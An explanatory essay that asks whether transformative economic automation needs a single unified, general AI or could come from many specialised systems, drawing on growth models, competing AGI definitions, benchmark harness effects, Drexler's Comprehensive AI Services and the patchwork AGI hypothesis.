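# Does AI have to be unified and general to automate the economy?

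## What is being claimed, and the concepts it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects an economy mostly by doing work that employers would otherwise pay people to do. This automation is transformative if it changes growth or employment on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Few doubt that a single system able to do almost any job, from keeping accounts and running a warehouse to arguing court cases and designing drugs, could eventually have that effect. Forecasters disagree about whether anything less would be enough. Thousands of narrow systems, each good at one job, might together have the same effect. AI that does only research might also speed up growth, even while accountants and warehouse staff keep working as before.

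Economists have only fairly recently begun to picture a single AI system that does everything. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, recall that a 2019 volume on the economics of AI dealt mainly with narrow systems that excelled at specific tasks. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, reason and use software, have since made general-purpose AI the usual starting point. But some people at the companies building it do not expect one system to do everything. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term with several incompatible definitions) may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal.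 Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) make an economic argument in *The Economics of Intelligence*. In summarising it, Imas calls the solo agent "the wrong economic object", because it is organisations that compete in a market, and AI's effect on them depends on how well agents work together as well as on each agent's skill.

### Unified, general and autonomous

Arguments about an AI system that can do everything tend to conflate three properties. A system is unified if one model or agent does the work, instead of many systems dividing it. It is more general the wider the range of tasks it can do, regardless of how well it does each one. It is autonomous if it can complete a task without a person directing or checking each step. Familiar examples combine these properties in different ways.

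| Example | Unified? | General? | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | No, it only plays chess | Yes, within a game |
| Driverless taxi service | No, separate systems drive the cars and match them to riders | No | Mostly, with staff on call for hard cases |
| Large language model agent | Yes | Yes, across many kinds of computer work | Depends on the task |
| Team of agents | No, the members divide the work | Yes, if the members cover different fields | Depends on the task |

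The last row matters most for what follows. A team can be general even if none of its members is, just as a hospital can treat almost any illness although no single doctor in it can. A team made up of copies of one broad model is an awkward case. The agents divide the work, but someone who thinks transformation needs a unified system could fairly reply that one model did all of it. That reply doesn't apply to a team of different specialists.

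Autonomy also matters economically because if a person has to check every step, the number of people available still limits how much work gets done, however many copies of the software are running.

### The three claims

The unity claim is that transformative automation needs a unified system. People who hold this view usually mean a system that is also general enough for nearly any job. The breadth claim is that transformative automation needs AI to cover most economically valuable tasks, whether through one system or many. The research-first claim is that automating research before most other work is enough to start accelerating growth.

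The breadth claim can be true even if the unity claim is false. Suppose five thousand specialised systems together come to do nine tenths of all paid work, and growth rises sharply. AI would then cover most tasks without a unified system. But if the unity claim is true, the breadth claim must be too, because a transformation that needs one system able to do nearly everything also needs AI to cover nearly everything. The unity claim, in its usual form, therefore adds a requirement to the breadth claim, and that requirement needs its own argument for why five thousand systems would leave gaps that one system would not.

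Standard growth theory doesn't show that AI must be unified to transform the economy. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the main models of growth under advanced AI. In the models of production, machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and the equations are the same whether one kind of machine is at work or a thousand kinds. Trammell and Korinek mention a possible advantage of integration in research: human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly, so a larger, well-integrated AI system might get more out of extra resources than a larger group of people does. That would be a reason to expect a unified system to speed things up, but it falls well short of showing that transformation is impossible without one.

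The research-first claim, that growth can begin to speed up while AI does research and little else, conflicts with the breadth claim, that this can't happen until AI covers most tasks. But Trammell and Korinek point out that automating research alone might produce only a temporary burst of faster progress, and that this burst would bring forward the machines that can do everything else. Someone can therefore believe that automated research starts the acceleration and that the full transformation won't come until AI covers most tasks. The research-first claim doesn't depend on whether AI is unified, since either one system or a team of specialised ones might do the research.

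Holden Karnofsky kept these possibilities separate in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He gave several conditions, any one of which would make AI count as transformative. One is AI that can fill all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives the transition. Another is AI that can do, unaided and at a cost similar to hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. Karnofsky said such systems might lack many human abilities, because better-than-human performance in a few domains could be enough. AI could therefore meet the definition by doing research or by doing a wide range of jobs, and neither route requires a single unified system.

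Several economists lean towards the view that AI needs to cover a broad range of tasks. Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In Restrepo's model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. This changes what "most tasks" has to mean, because AI that covers 95 percent of tasks but misses a bottleneck could do less for growth than AI that covers fewer tasks but every bottleneck. Agrawal and colleagues summarise a related result about innovation, in which Ben Jones found that broad task coverage matters more than narrow superintelligence because physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back even unlimited intelligence.

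80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from a career-advice non-profit, describes two camps. The research-first camp, made up largely of people from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, expects AI to become especially good at coding and AI research, so that millions of digital researchers improve AI inside data centres while daily life looks much as it did. The other camp, mostly economists, expects a slower acceleration over five to twenty years, driven by chips and robots. Trammell and Korinek's review gives the economists some support. Automating production alone raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone is more likely to have only a moderate effect, but it is also more likely to cause growth more explosive than automated production could with technology improving at its usual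 pace.

### The economic ideas behind them

A job consists of several tasks. A pharmacist checks prescriptions, counts pills, advises customers and orders stock, and software may take over checking prescriptions years before it can advise customers. Economists who study automation therefore often use a task-based model, in which the economy's output comes from many tasks, each done by either people or machines. The list of tasks changes over time. Trammell and Korinek note that web developers and data scientists do work that hardly existed a few decades ago, so counting the current tasks that AI can do may understate how much work remains to be automated.

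Workers can produce more per hour because they have more or better equipment, which economists call capital deepening. The growth in output that remains after accounting for extra hours of work and extra capital is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which economists treat as the best available proxy for technological progress. Because TFP is a residual, it also includes the effects of other things, such as better management.

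Capital deepening on its own runs into a limit, which Davidson (2021) illustrates with laptops in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them raises output. Another billion raises it by less. After ten billion, the next billion hardly matters, because a laptop needs someone to use it and there are only so many people. If a factory could also make AI systems able to do any work a person could do on a laptop, the shortage of users would disappear, and far more laptops would be worth making.

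In that example, the elasticity of substitution (σ) has changed. It measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. A bus company with forty buses and forty drivers gains almost nothing by buying a forty-first bus. The σ between buses and drivers is below 1, which means the scarce input limits output. If the buses drive themselves, extra buses make up for missing drivers, and σ is high. Trammell and Korinek put σ between capital and labour in today's economy at no more than 1. Their central question is whether AI will make machines a close enough substitute for people that accumulating machines can drive growth by itself. The same measure applies between tasks. When σ between tasks is low, a single essential task that improves slowly is a weak link that holds back total output, however much the other tasks improve.

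Research is also limited because ideas tend to get harder to find as a technology advances. Economists use β to describe how quickly this happens. If β is zero, a research team of constant size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the percentage improvement the same team can make each year. In the computer chip industry, efficiency doubled roughly every eighteen months for decades, but the industry had to keep hiring more researchers to maintain that pace.

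Whether automated research can overcome β depends on a feedback loop, a process whose output feeds back in as an input. Davidson describes one that may have run through most of history. New ideas, such as better farming methods, made it possible to feed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, which broke the loop, and growth there has been roughly steady since. AI could restore the loop if ideas led to more AI systems and those systems produced more ideas. In different versions of this loop, AI might improve chip designs, build robots that build more robots, or improve AI algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, which is the software-only loop. A loop doesn't guarantee acceleration, because if β is high enough, each round yields less than the one before.

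Growth is exponential when its rate stays constant, as with savings at a fixed rate of interest, and explosive when the rate itself keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the difference with robots that build more robots. If each robot builds the same number of new robots every year, their numbers grow exponentially, perhaps very fast. If the robots also get better at building robots, their numbers might double in the first year and triple in the second.

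### How large a change counts

In Karnofsky's short definition, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers regularly took this to mean something smaller, so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change after the first industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that current AI has large effects, such as reorganising businesses or letting governments watch whole populations, that still fall far short of Karnofsky's definition.

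A comparison with history is hard to test, and later writers have put numbers on it. Tom Davidson sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. At that rate, output doubles every two to three years instead of every twenty to thirty, as it does now. A change like the spread of electricity in British and American factories and homes, which took about seventy years, would take seven. The 30 percent threshold is a convention, and it doesn't quite match the idea of a rising growth rate, because growth could hold steady at 30 percent. For example, 80,000 Hours cites a model by the research group Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 push growth to 30 percent a year, which meets Davidson's threshold but is still exponential.

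*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets a lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity (TFP) growth to at least three to five times its historical average. World output has grown by only about 3 percent a year since 1900, and TFP accounts for just part of that, so this threshold is well under 30 percent a year. For comparison, Syverson (2026) discusses a recent rise in US productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, but is unsure how much of it AI explains, because the rise began when AI investment was still small.

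Forecasts fall all along this range. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has modelled modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, and the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) gives their growth rates. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years before naming a growth rate, because rates that look small compound into very large changes.

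| Yearly growth | Time to double | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 29 years | Anthropic's modest scenario |
| 3% | 23 years | World economy since 1900 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | Moll and Imas's example of "twice as rich in fifteen years" |
| 5.4% | 13 years | Anthropic's substantial scenario |
| 15.4% | 5 years | Anthropic's extreme scenario |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson's mark for explosive growth |

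How much growth counts as transformative affects which of the three claims looks plausible. Specialised systems that cover a fraction of all tasks might well add a percentage point or two to growth, and if that is enough, AI doesn't need to be broad, let alone unified. For 30 percent growth, Davidson thinks AI would have to replace workers in most jobs, including frontier research, starting businesses and running factories. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing very quickly, but they consider even 10 percent growth extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They argue that double-digit growth requires several conditions at once, including fast automation across the whole economy and an explosion in technology from automated research. They have bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

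## How definitions of AGI treat unity and breadth

Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) explains that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks abilities that others require. What a definition implies for automation depends partly on whether one system has to do all the work, how wide a range of tasks it must cover, and whether the test is what the AI earns or what it can do.

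### Definitions based on paid work

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" makes this ambiguous. It could mean that each system outperforms humans at most paid work, which would make each one general. It could also mean that the systems do so collectively, in which case five thousand specialised systems would qualify if they needed little supervision. OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which keeps the plural but drops the economic test.

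The Charter is also vague about breadth, because it doesn't mention physical work. The Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) suggests that OpenAI didn't mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. A great deal of paid work is physical, such as nursing, building and cooking, so the Charter sets a much lower bar if physical work doesn't count.

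OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, an early investor, needed a more exact test of AGI, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed. According to documents that the press described in 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would exist when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that its earliest investors were entitled to. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technical progress (OpenAI, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause was gone.

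A definition of AGI based on profit requires neither unity nor breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

### Definitions based on ability

Morris and colleagues object to economic tests for a different reason. AI earns money only once someone deploys it, and laws, ethical concerns or social resistance might prevent that. They would call a system AGI as soon as it had shown it could do the tasks. By their definition, AGI could exist for years without affecting the economy.

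Morris and colleagues rate AI on two scales. Performance is how well it does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, beats every human expert at its one task, so they class it as superhuman but narrow. "Competent AGI" would do at least as well as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They place the Charter's threshold nearer to "Exceptional AGI", which performs at the 99th percentile. Two people who both predict AGI by 2030 could therefore have very different machines in mind. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately, because people might build AGI and still decide to check everything it does.

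"Levels of AGI" doesn't discuss whether several systems could count as one, and its examples suggest different answers. It would rate even a fully self-driving car as narrow, so an economy with a superhuman specialist AI in every trade might contain no AGI. But its example of a general system that isn't AI is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where many people do small online tasks for pay. If a crowd of people can count as one general system, it's hard to see why a crowd of specialised AI systems couldn't.

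Their framework also has only two degrees of generality, narrow and general, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They add that generality alone isn't enough to change society, because a technology must also keep improving, spread throughout the economy and lead to complementary inventions.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each one 10 percent of a total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide a gap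 like this, since an AI that scored 90 percent overall and zero on that ability would have a form of amnesia.

An AI could score 100 percent by this standard and still be unable to do most jobs, because no single person can do most jobs. Like most well-educated adults, it might be unable to draft a patent or land an aircraft. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are defining human-level AI, "not economy-level AI", and that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

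Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is the strictest of these about unity. Developers often make up for a model's poor memory by giving it a search tool or a very long input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. They are more open to a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Google DeepMind's later *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) takes a similar approach to defining AGI. It sets out the human mental abilities that AGI should match and proposes comparing AI with people on each.

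At the other extreme of breadth, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, the range is every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over all environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the result is a theoretical definition that researchers can't apply directly to real agents. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a property of an individual, but their formula depends only on what the agent takes in and what it does. A thousand specialised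 programs wired to one input and one output would get the same score as a single program that behaved identically.

### Definitions based on learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and so probably could have learned many other things. Chollet argues that we can't conclude the same about a chess program, because the intelligence involved was mostly its programmers', and therefore measures learning rather than skill. The definition covers tasks within human experience, a range that Chollet admits is "general" only in a limited sense.

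Chollet also accepts that performance is the right measure when the only aim is to do a specified task. Much paid work is like this. An employer who needs payroll processed every month doesn't need a system that can learn chess, though the ability to learn may become useful when the tax rules change.

Chollet's paper also distinguishes between judging a program alone and judging it together with its developer. If a program can handle a new situation only because its developer foresaw it and wrote a rule for it, the program looks adaptable when judged alone, but much less so when the developer counts as part of the system. This distinction bears on unity because an economy of specialised AI can be judged in the same two ways. None of the systems might be able to learn a new trade, but the systems and their engineers together could, by building another system to do it.

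*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues including Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, proposes dropping the term AGI. It sorts existing definitions by whether the AI must be able to do tasks straight away or be able to learn them, and by whether those tasks are anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. For example, the Charter's definition concerns doing important human work, while Chollet's concerns learning.

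They criticize all of these definitions. They argue that an AI that could do anything is impossible with finite resources, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem. An AI that can do only what humans do wouldn't be general either, in their view, because humans aren't general. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but ordinary software beats him easily, and no human can navigate by echolocation as a bat does. They also argue that task-based definitions are hard to test because the list of tasks keeps growing.

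Their replacement for AGI, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They would build strong specialists and combine them where necessary, because they don't expect one model to do everything at once. For example, they think different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry.

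Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already rejected the premise that humans aren't general. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, they argue that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain is general in principle because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

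For the economy, how much one person learns in practice matters more than what they could learn in principle. Hardly anyone trains as both a surgeon and an electrician, and a city gets its range of skills from many specialists who share an ability to learn. That supports the emphasis on adaptability. But SAI is no easier to reach than most versions of AGI, since it must be able to surpass people at everything they do. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't say what makes a task useful. Without that, nobody knows which skills to time the AI on, so their measure is open to much the same complaint they make about the Charter.

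| Definition | Must one system do it all? | Range of tasks | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Unclear | Most paid work | Outperforming people at the work |
| Former Microsoft contract | No | Anything profitable enough | About $100 billion in profit |
| Morris and colleagues | Not stated | Most non-physical tasks | Ability, whether or not anyone uses it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, with few outside aids | Mental abilities of one educated adult | Score on ten abilities |
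| Legg and Hutter | One agent, however it works inside | Every computable environment | Achieving goals |
| Chollet | Depends on what counts as the system | Tasks within human experience | Efficiency of learning |
| Goldfeder and colleagues (SAI) | No, specialists can combine | Anything humans can do, and useful tasks beyond that | Speed of learning |

### When the definition settles the argument

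If AGI means AI that outperforms people at most paid work, then "mass automation needs AGI" is true almost by definition, since AI that had taken over most paid work would usually be better at it than the people it replaced. The exceptions are cases where the machine is worse but much cheaper, as with automated telephone menus. Forecasters can learn almost nothing from the statement about what kind of AI to expect. It also doesn't support the claim that the AI must be unified, because a large collection of specialised systems could meet the same definition.

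An argument can go wrong when the meaning of AGI shifts partway through. A forecaster might say that mass automation needs AGI, that AGI is a single system with the mental range of an educated adult, and that mass automation therefore needs such a system. The first premise is nearly true under the Charter's definition, while the second comes from Hendrycks and colleagues. Neither definition supports both premises. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, whether mass automation needs AGI is an open empirical question.

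Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this confusion by giving the economic milestones their own names. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. "Recursive AI" does all AI research and development without human input. They say that some important kinds of AI may arrive before AGI and others after it. The two terms correspond roughly to the breadth claim and the research-first claim, except that both definitions begin with "an AI". To leave unity open, they would have to begin with "one or more AI systems".

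*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests one claim against different definitions of AGI. The claim is that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that the claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the levels of Morris and colleagues, the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's learning efficiency. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions, because there was no evidence on how much labour AI had replaced. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and before the latest models came out, so the individual verdicts are less informative than how much they vary between definitions.

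### The "AGI era" of September 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports his view that AGI had come in bits and pieces, with no single big moment. In Brockman's view, Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does, moving through spreadsheets, forms and websites, could mark the start of the era. A few days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

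Others disagreed, partly because they had other definitions in mind. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that Astra had matched all human mental abilities, and expected it to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Such failures would count against Astra under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, but an AI could fail a child's puzzle and still outperform people at most paid work. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to both of OpenAI's definitions. She argued that what counts as economically valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, or at what.

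Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago. Musser reports that he argues the first large language models were barely articulate but already general, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. If he is right, the world has had AGI for several years without mass automation, so generality alone isn't enough to automate the economy.

The launch offered little evidence about whether GPT-6 Astra meets the Charter's test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable work. Astra's skill at using a computer is relevant to many office jobs, but it doesn't show that Astra outperforms people at most of them.

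The declaration also had no contractual effect, because the Microsoft clause was gone. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

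### What counts as one system

Astra's results on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show how hard it can be to say what counts as part of a system. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar computer games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the benchmark launched in March, ARC Prize (2026), which runs it, found that people could solve all of the games and that leading AI models scored 0.26 percent.

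In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported headline scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for the same model. The scores differed because ARC Prize used two different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which gave Astra access to OpenAI's features for preserving its hidden reasoning between steps and condensing long conversations.

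Extra reasoning effort doesn't explain the gap, because Astra scored 62.7 percent at its maximum effort and 99.9 percent at a lower setting. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. At the "low" setting, Astra scored 17.5 percent with the Standard harness and 98.0 percent with the Provider Adapter. Another company's harness appears to have had a similar effect on a different model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its software raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from about 30 percent to nearly 100.

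Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("How will we know AGI has really arrived?"), argues that the 62.7 percent score is closer to the ability of the model alone, while the 99.9 percent score measures a whole system that engineers have optimised. Wu considers both scores genuine, since nobody uses AI without some software around it. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, but it now publishes both kinds of score. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

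ARC Prize also tested Astra, a general model, in a setup where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote three specialised programs, one to find routes, one to handle combat and one to predict the guards' patrols, and then used them to play the game. ARC Prize credits the result to the model and its tools together.

The unity claim depends on whether the software attached to a model counts as part of the system, though an employer who pays for finished work has little reason to care. If a model and everything attached to it count as one system, then a hundred specialised models behind a single interface might too, and the unity claim would add almost nothing to the breadth claim. If only the bare model counts, the unity claim is much stronger, and a model that automated most jobs with the help of good surrounding software would prove it wrong.

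## How many specialised systems could together cover most work

Nobody knows how many specialised systems it would take to cover most paid work, and any fixed number would soon be out of date because the tasks people are paid for keep changing. An account of automation by specialised systems therefore has to explain how new systems are developed, as well as how existing ones divide up a job. Drexler (2019) explains both in *Reframing Superintelligence* with a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

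### Services that build services

Drexler starts from tasks rather than minds. A service is anything an AI system does for a person or another system, such as translating a document or planning a car's route. Each service is bounded, meaning that it takes an input, uses limited time and computing power to process it, and returns a result. A bounded service may still draw on broad knowledge. Some knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology might improve a system's translations, but the system would use it only to translate.

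Complex services come from combining simpler ones, and some services do nothing except coordinate others. A service that designs bridges, for example, might call on one that models wind and another that estimates costs.

Drexler then treats developing new services as a service too. It involves working out what a client wants, suggesting a design, asking about anything unclear, building and testing the system, watching how it performs and upgrading it. When a new kind of work appears, the development services build a system to do it. The translation system doesn't need any machinery for building AI.

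In 2019 people did most of this development work, though software was already searching for better neural network designs among options that people defined. Drexler expects AI to take over the work gradually. He argues that if advances in AI can gradually automate all human tasks, AI will also come to do the parts of AI research that people still do, since those are human tasks too. As AI does more of the development, new services should become quicker to build and should together cover a wider range of tasks, without any single system ever having to do them all. Drexler calls the end point "asymptotically comprehensive", meaning that coverage keeps getting closer to every task.

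The weak point in this reasoning is its first premise, Drexler's explicit assumption that AI will be able to automate all human tasks. CAIS is therefore an argument about what form automation could take if it happens, and it gives little reason to expect automation to reach any particular job.

CAIS might itself contain a general system, since a service that could build a system for any job would need to understand something about every job. Drexler answers that development also breaks down into bounded tasks, which different systems can do. If he's wrong, and only a single very broad system can design good specialists, that system would do the development work while the specialists did the accounting, the translating and everything else. Automation would then depend on a unified system for development, which is a much weaker requirement than having one system do nearly all the work.

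### What language models changed

Drexler published the report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

After the release of GPT-4, Drexler argued that CAIS still described reality fairly well. Companies adapt a general model to a particular job by training it further or giving it instructions, and the adapted version is often cheaper and more reliable at that job. On this view, general ability makes specialised systems easier to produce. But Drexler conceded that language models made a general agent look much easier to build than he had thought in 2019, when his report argued that packing many abilities into one system would be needlessly complicated.

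This makes it harder to say what would count against the unity claim. An insurance company might have a hundred AI assistants, one for flood claims, one for contracts and so on, all based on the same language model. If they differ only in their instructions, one model does all the work. If further training has changed each assistant's weights, they are separate models derived from the same one, and the flood assistant may be bad at contracts. CAIS can accommodate both cases, but only the second clearly involves many specialised systems.

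### Objections to splitting up the work

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler at length and remained sceptical of many of its conclusions. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) describes a dilemma in which it is harder to make sure that more powerful services are safe, but less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

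The second half of the dilemma matters more for the economy, and it rests partly on the claim that many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. Ngo's example is writing his comments, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had built up from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. It's hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and then pass that understanding to another that did the writing. Ngo accepts that a general AI might have separate parts, but he objects to parts whose roles people have to specify or understand, because systems that learned their own internal organisation were already beating hand-designed ones in 2019.

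He also points out that people use much the same mental abilities for most of what they do. A lawyer, a nurse and a shop manager all need to read, plan and explain things. If thousands of services each need those abilities, it would probably be more efficient to build one system that has them and can learn new tasks quickly. This has largely proved true of language models, whose developers train the shared abilities once, at great expense, and then reuse them.

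Finally, Ngo expects companies to merge their services over time. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's recommended strategy or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive, and the two AIs become parts of a larger system that makes the decisions. Whatever coordinates the services would need a broad understanding of the world, so it might itself be general.

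Still, Ngo is broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly all cognitive tasks better than people. Accepting that idea means rejecting the unity claim, at least for mental work. He disagrees with Drexler mostly about which kind of system will dominate in the long run and which is more dangerous. In support of the idea, he suggested that AI might learn to imitate lawyers from large numbers of court documents without learning to reason in general ways. That now looks less likely, because language models became broad before they could replace whole professions.

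The writer Gwern Branwen has made a different argument, that AI agents will outcompete AI tools. A tool offers advice and waits for a person to act on it. An agent should be faster because it acts for itself, and better at the task because it can also choose what to look up or try next. This is a good reason to expect AI to become more autonomous, but it doesn't show that AI has to be unified or general, since an autonomous system can be specialised, as a driverless car is.

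### Patchwork AGI

Drexler's model relies on a supply of new services. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus instead on how existing agents might combine, possibly without anyone planning the result. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They compare such a network to a company, or to a research institute that can solve problems too broad for any one scientist.

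When an agent in the network receives a task it can't do well, it delegates the task to whichever agent has the most skill or the right tools. If no agent can do the whole task, the network splits it into smaller ones. Agents therefore need a standard way to find one another and exchange requests. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent are early versions of such a standard. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of these standards could matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills. They also think a central coordinator might be unnecessary, because agents could look one another up and buy the help they need.

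Their worked example is a financial analysis report:

1. Agent A takes the request and asks Agent B to gather market news and company filings.
2. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends in those figures.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can produce a financial analysis that, by assumption, none of its members could produce alone. The example illustrates the mechanism clearly but is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the agents differ mainly in their tools. A general model with a search engine, a document reader and somewhere to run code could take all four roles. The example would be more persuasive if Agent C knew something about accounting that Agent A couldn't get from any tool.

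Tomašev and colleagues also expect a patchwork because of cost. The most advanced models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still be slightly cheaper. The saving varies by task, and it has to cover the cost of finding the specialist, connecting it to everything else and checking its work. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the network will remain sparse if these costs stay high. They compare the situation to the spread of electricity and computers, when firms spent heavily on reorganising before productivity rose.

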